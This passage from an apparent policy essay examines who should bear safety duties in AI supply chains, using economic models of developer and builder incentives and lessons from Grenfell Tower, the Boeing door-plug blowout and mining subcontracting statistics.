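| 49 for the builder | 0 | 49 | 49 | $245,000 | $4,900 |
| 60 for the builder | 5.2 | 54.8 | 60 | About $297,000 | $0 |
| 100 for the builder | 29.3 | 70.7 | 100 | About $414,000 | $0 |
| 50 for the developer, 100 for the builder | 50 | 50 | 100 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

A standard of 30 changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved by stopping. The damage is greatest just above 37.5, where stopping first becomes profitable. Laufer and colleagues prove that this result cannot occur once the standard reaches the level the companies would choose on their own, which is 50 in this example. A strict standard for the builder alone can therefore make the product much safer, but it leaves the builder with no profit.

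Standards for both companies produce the same safety and leave both better off than no rule. The companies need the rule to make their promises believable to each other. Without it, once the developer had put in its 50 points, the builder would earn most by adding only 25.

The table holds the revenue split fixed. In the paper's example with a standard of 49, the companies negotiate the split after hearing about the rule. The developer then takes about 88 percent of the revenue and adds almost as much safety as before, but the product still has only 49 points. The paper also proves that, with costs of this form, some weak standard for the builder will backfire under any split that gives both companies a share. The range of harmful standards is wider when the developer takes more of the revenue, which matters because small builders have little bargaining power.

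Laufer uses a restaurant analogy in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* If the law requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of large suppliers, the suppliers may relax their own checks.

### Standards and damages work differently

The result assumes that safety is a single quantity that either company can supply. That is roughly true when the model invents a dose, because the builder can check the note against the transcript. It is less true when the model follows instructions hidden in the text it reads. If the builder cannot make up for that weakness, it has to stop selling the product, and the developer loses the revenue too.

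Another assumption in the model is that customers notice safety and pay for it. If hospitals could not tell a safe assistant from an unsafe one, neither company would earn more by making the assistant safer, and even a weak standard would probably be an improvement.

More importantly, the prime contractor's rule makes the builder pay for harm rather than setting a minimum standard. Laufer and colleagues do not analyse that kind of rule, but their formulas extend to it easily. Suppose the builder's expected damages fall by $2,000 for every point of safety in the product. Each point is now worth $7,000 to the builder, so it adds 35 points instead of 25. The builder does this whatever the developer does, so the developer gains nothing by cutting back and still adds 25. The product's safety rises from 50 points to 60, as long as the builder still finds the product worth selling.

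In this model, making the builder pay does not make products less safe, but it gives the developer no new reason to improve safety. If the developer could add safety at a quarter of the builder's cost, the same damages would add 40 points of safety if the developer paid them and only 10 if the builder did, which illustrates the least-cost-avoider argument. The builder could pass the damages on to the developer through its contract, but the standard terms cap what it can recover.

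*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economics of accident law to argue that when several companies can each reduce a risk, a rule that exempts one of them from liability encourages that company to invest too little in reducing it.

### A rival model without the backfiring

By contrast, in the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), a minimum standard for builders never reduces the developer's investment in safety training. One developer serves several competing builders, and only the builders bear the cost of accidents. The developer invests in safety training and negotiates a fee with each builder, and then the builders decide how much training to add.

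Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler costs in the earlier model and to its treatment of competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. Tsoy's developer negotiates its fee after investing, so a builder that would have to repair a poor model can insist on paying less for it. In the earlier model, the companies fix the split before the developer decides how much to do. A builder that buys a hosted model at a list price fits neither case exactly, because it cannot negotiate but may be able to switch to a competitor.

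The developer in Tsoy's model can still invest too little in safety because it receives only part of the benefit it creates. All the builders would gain if they jointly paid for a safer AI model, but each negotiates alone. A very strict rule can also drive companies out of the market. Both models assume perfect compliance, and Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. Neither uses data on how developers have behaved, so they can show what might happen but not how often it does.

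*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models similar companies but studies how competition and computing subsidies affect what consumers gain, and does not include safety duties. In the model, rules that strengthen competition over quality always help consumers, while rules that strengthen competition over price help only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Lower prices can give builders less reason to spend on fine-tuning. The result about quality suggests that hospitals might gain from published error rates, whoever the law makes responsible.

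### Grenfell Tower

The construction industry has long put one company in charge of a project, sometimes with bad results. On June 14, 2017, fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in aluminium panels with a plastic core that burned fiercely. Rydon was the design and build contractor, so it had promised the client both the design and the work. Its subcontractor Harley installed the cladding, and Studio E was the architect.

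The public inquiry into the fire published its final report in September 2024. Rydon had stressed to the inquiry that it did not design or specify the cladding, according to ITV News' *Grenfell Tower final report* (2024). Studio E had argued that its job was to guide the building's appearance and that others were responsible for fire safety. Dezeen's *Grenfell Tower* quotes the report's conclusion that all three firms failed to identify their own responsibilities for important parts of the design, and that each "assumed that someone else was responsible" for matters affecting fire safety.

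The contract gave Rydon overall responsibility, but that did not make anyone check whether the panels would burn. The report criticised the three firms for "a casual approach to contractual relations". Their behaviour resembles that of the developer in the economic model, who does less because another company will make up for it, except that at Grenfell no other company did. The same firms might have been just as careless under separate contracts, so the case does not show that the prime contractor's rule made the building more dangerous. It does show that a company can accept responsibility for the whole job without understanding what it has accepted.

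The lawyer for Arconic, which made the panels, blamed the way the refurbishment had combined them with other combustible materials, a defence that a model developer might use. The inquiry nevertheless found that Arconic had deliberately concealed how dangerous its product was. A prime contractor can ask a supplier for test results, but the contractor's responsibility to the customer does not make the supplier answer honestly.

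Even so, others besides Arconic could have known of the danger. The report concluded that a reasonably competent architect would have recognised it and warned the client.

### The Boeing door plug

Boeing had far more control over its product than Rydon seems to have used. On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, flew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed through 14,830 feet. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2025), in *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, found that the four bolts that should have held the plug were missing before the flight.

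Boeing's supplier Spirit AeroSystems built the fuselage in Kansas and sent it by rail to Boeing's factory near Seattle. Boeing inspected it on arrival and found badly installed rivets, according to AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Blowout*. Up to this point the prime contractor rule was working as it should, because Boeing had found a supplier's mistake before it reached the customer, and Spirit's employees came to the factory to replace the rivets.

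Someone had to open the door plug to give them access. On September 18, 2023, workers opened it without creating the record that Boeing's procedures required. They closed it the next day, and nobody inspected it because there was no record. The specialists who were supposed to open and close door plugs were not on shift when workers closed it. Good Morning America reports that only one of the 24 people on Boeing's door team had training and experience in removing a plug.

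The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory workers adequately. Boeing could most easily have prevented the accident, so it is poor evidence against holding the prime contractor responsible. The accident better supports the view that repairs need the same inspection as the original work. If the hospital's builder changes its note template to work around a fault in the model, and nobody records the change or repeats the tests, the repair can introduce a worse error than the one it fixed.

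Boeing completed its purchase of Spirit in December 2025. A prime contractor can sometimes buy a supplier it cannot rely on, but the hospital's builder could hardly buy the developer of its hosted model.

### Subcontracting and accident rates

Two famous failures are weak evidence of what usually happens. Mining has some of the better statistics because US law requires mine operators, and contractors who do certain types of work at mines, to report accidents.

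In *Factors Associated With Fatal Mining Injuries Among Contractors and Operators*, Muzaffar, Cummings and colleagues (2013) examined reports on 157,410 US miners from 1998 to 2007. Of the 14,634 who worked for contractors, 155 (1.06 percent) died, compared with 544 (0.38 percent) of the 142,776 who worked directly for the mine's operator. The odds that a reported accident was fatal were 2.8 times as high for contractors' workers (95 percent confidence interval 2.3 to 3.4). Contractors' workers averaged 1.6 years of experience at the mine where the accident happened, compared with 7.5 years for operators' workers, and their accidents more often came after eight hours of work. Working for a contractor was still associated with death after the researchers adjusted for such differences.

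These figures show how severe the reported accidents were, not how often accidents happened. If contractors don't report some minor injuries, deaths will make up a larger share of the accidents they do report. Older figures cited in the same paper suggest that contractors may be underreporting. At surface mines other than coal mines, from 1992 to 1994, contractors' workers did 10 percent of the hours and suffered 29 percent of the deaths, but only 6 percent of the injuries that caused lost workdays or permanent disability. Per hour, they were about 3.7 times as likely to die as the operators' employees, yet roughly 40 percent less likely to have one of those injuries. Contractors may do more of the work in which accidents tend to be fatal, leave more injuries unreported, or both.

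*The Impact of Contract Operations on Safety in Underground Coal Mines* comes closer to measuring the effect of contracting out. It compares contractor-run and owner-run coal mines in Kentucky from 1999 to 2013, adjusting for other differences between them. At mines with the equivalent of 15 or fewer full-time workers, the reported rate of traumatic injuries was 57 percent higher under contractors. Larger contractor-run mines had no statistically significant increase. A plausible explanation is that very small firms cannot afford safety staff, but the result does not prove it.

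A US government analysis, *A Deeper Look At Contractor Injuries In Underground Coal Mines*, found that larger contracting firms tended to have higher injury rates than smaller ones. It also notes that the federal database does not assign contractors' hours to individual mines, which makes it hard to compare contractors with operators at the same site. *Data mining of accidents in Spanish underground mines in the period 2003–2021* found that outside workers made up 34 percent of Spain's underground mining workforce but only 6 to 15 percent of those injured in three common kinds of collision with moving objects. The study covers only one type of accident. It also counts workers instead of hours, so outside workers may have been injured less often because they spent less time near the machines.

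Working hours are another complication. A UNSW summary of research on Australian mining (2024) reports that contractors at metal mines averaged almost 66 hours a week, against 52 for direct employees. Long hours cause accidents, so adjusting for them can hide part of the harm that contracting does. Not adjusting for them overstates the harm if contractors would have worked long hours anyway.

The evidence for construction itself is thinner. *An Institutional System Proposal for Advanced Occupational Safety and Labor Standards*, a study of the Turkish industry, reviews earlier work and concludes that layers of subcontracting weaken coordination and supervision and increase accidents. It describes how competition pushes down subcontractors' prices and how payment by results encourages long hours, but it does not measure how much subcontracting increases accidents.

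None of this research tests the prime contractor's rule directly. The studies compare contracted work with work done in-house, but a test of the rule would have to compare contracted work under a responsible prime contractor with similar work without one. The studies also count injured workers, not customers harmed by the finished product. Their most useful lesson for AI, though modest, is that contracting out can add risk, particularly when the firm doing the work is small or its people do not know the site. A prime contractor has to address that risk as well as pay for it.

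### What a prime contractor needs

The prime contractor on a building site decides who enters and can order a worker down from an unsafe scaffold. An application builder has this kind of control over its own software and over an open-weight model that it runs itself, but almost none over a hosted model. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single entity controls an entire AI supply chain.

Boeing and the builder are more evenly matched on inspection. Boeing could find bad rivets by looking at the fuselage, and the builder can find invented doses by testing notes. The builder has an advantage, because software can automatically record every change and block each one until the tests have passed. That would prevent the kind of missing record that let the door plug leave the factory without bolts. But the builder's software cannot record a change that a supplier makes to a hosted model without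 notice. Hopkins and Klyman (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that AI supply chains also lack the separable parts and backups that elsewhere make failures easy to isolate and correct.

Licensing gives a contractor some assurance about firms it does not know well. *The Registry of Accredited Companies in the Construction Sector in Spain* describes an official register of construction companies that is meant to help control risks on site. The hospital's builder has no comparable register of fine-tuners that test their models properly, so it has to find out for itself.

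The customer needs a way to penalize the prime contractor, and the prime contractor needs a way to put pressure on its suppliers. The hospital's builder may face damages and, if its product counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, eventually fines. A building contractor can withhold payment until a roofer returns to fix a leak, but a company that builds on a hosted model will probably lose access to it if it stops paying. Insurers can add pressure by inspecting a product before they cover it, provided the policy does not exclude AI.

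The builder of the hospital's assistant therefore has most of what it needs to answer for its own software and for the open-weight model. It has some of what it needs for the fine-tuner and the drug database, since it can write specifications for them and replace them if they fail. It can only test the hosted model or stop using it.

### Whether the rule failed or its enforcement did

Defenders of the prime contractor's rule can reply that Grenfell and the door plug show weak enforcement, not a fault in the rule. Rydon could have asked whether the panels would burn. Boeing had procedures that would have revealed the missing bolts. Both companies neglected duties they already had, and public officials failed to notice.

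The official findings support this reply. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* explains that the need for building control approval should have revealed errors in the design or materials before the work started. After the door plug hearing, the NTSB found that the Federal Aviation Administration had not made sure Boeing dealt with "repetitive and systemic" problems in its process for removing parts. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called the agency "the absolute last barrier of defense", according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing led to Alaska Airlines door*.

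People can blame weak enforcement when almost any rule fails, though, so it helps to ask whether the accident would still have happened if the prime contractor had met all its duties. Meeting them would have prevented the Boeing accident, because an inspector would have seen that the bolts were missing. It would probably have prevented the Grenfell fire too, since a competent designer would have rejected the panels. The same goes for the transcript that the hospital's builder cut off and the wrong doses that a simple check would have caught. But if a developer changes a hosted model overnight without notice, even a careful builder may deliver wrong notes until its next round of tests, and fining the builder more heavily would not give it earlier warning of the change.

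In the economic model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak standard for the builder alone makes the product less safe, even though they assume that every company that stays in the market obeys the standard. Better enforcement therefore does not remove the problem. The remedy in their model is to set a standard for the developer as well.

The reply also assumes that an enforcer exists. Buildings and aircraft need official approval before people use them, yet officials still missed the panels and the faults in Boeing's process. Many AI products, possibly including the hospital's assistant, can be sold without such approval. A new inspector with authority only over builders could check the notes but would have no right to find out whether the model's developer had stopped running its own tests.
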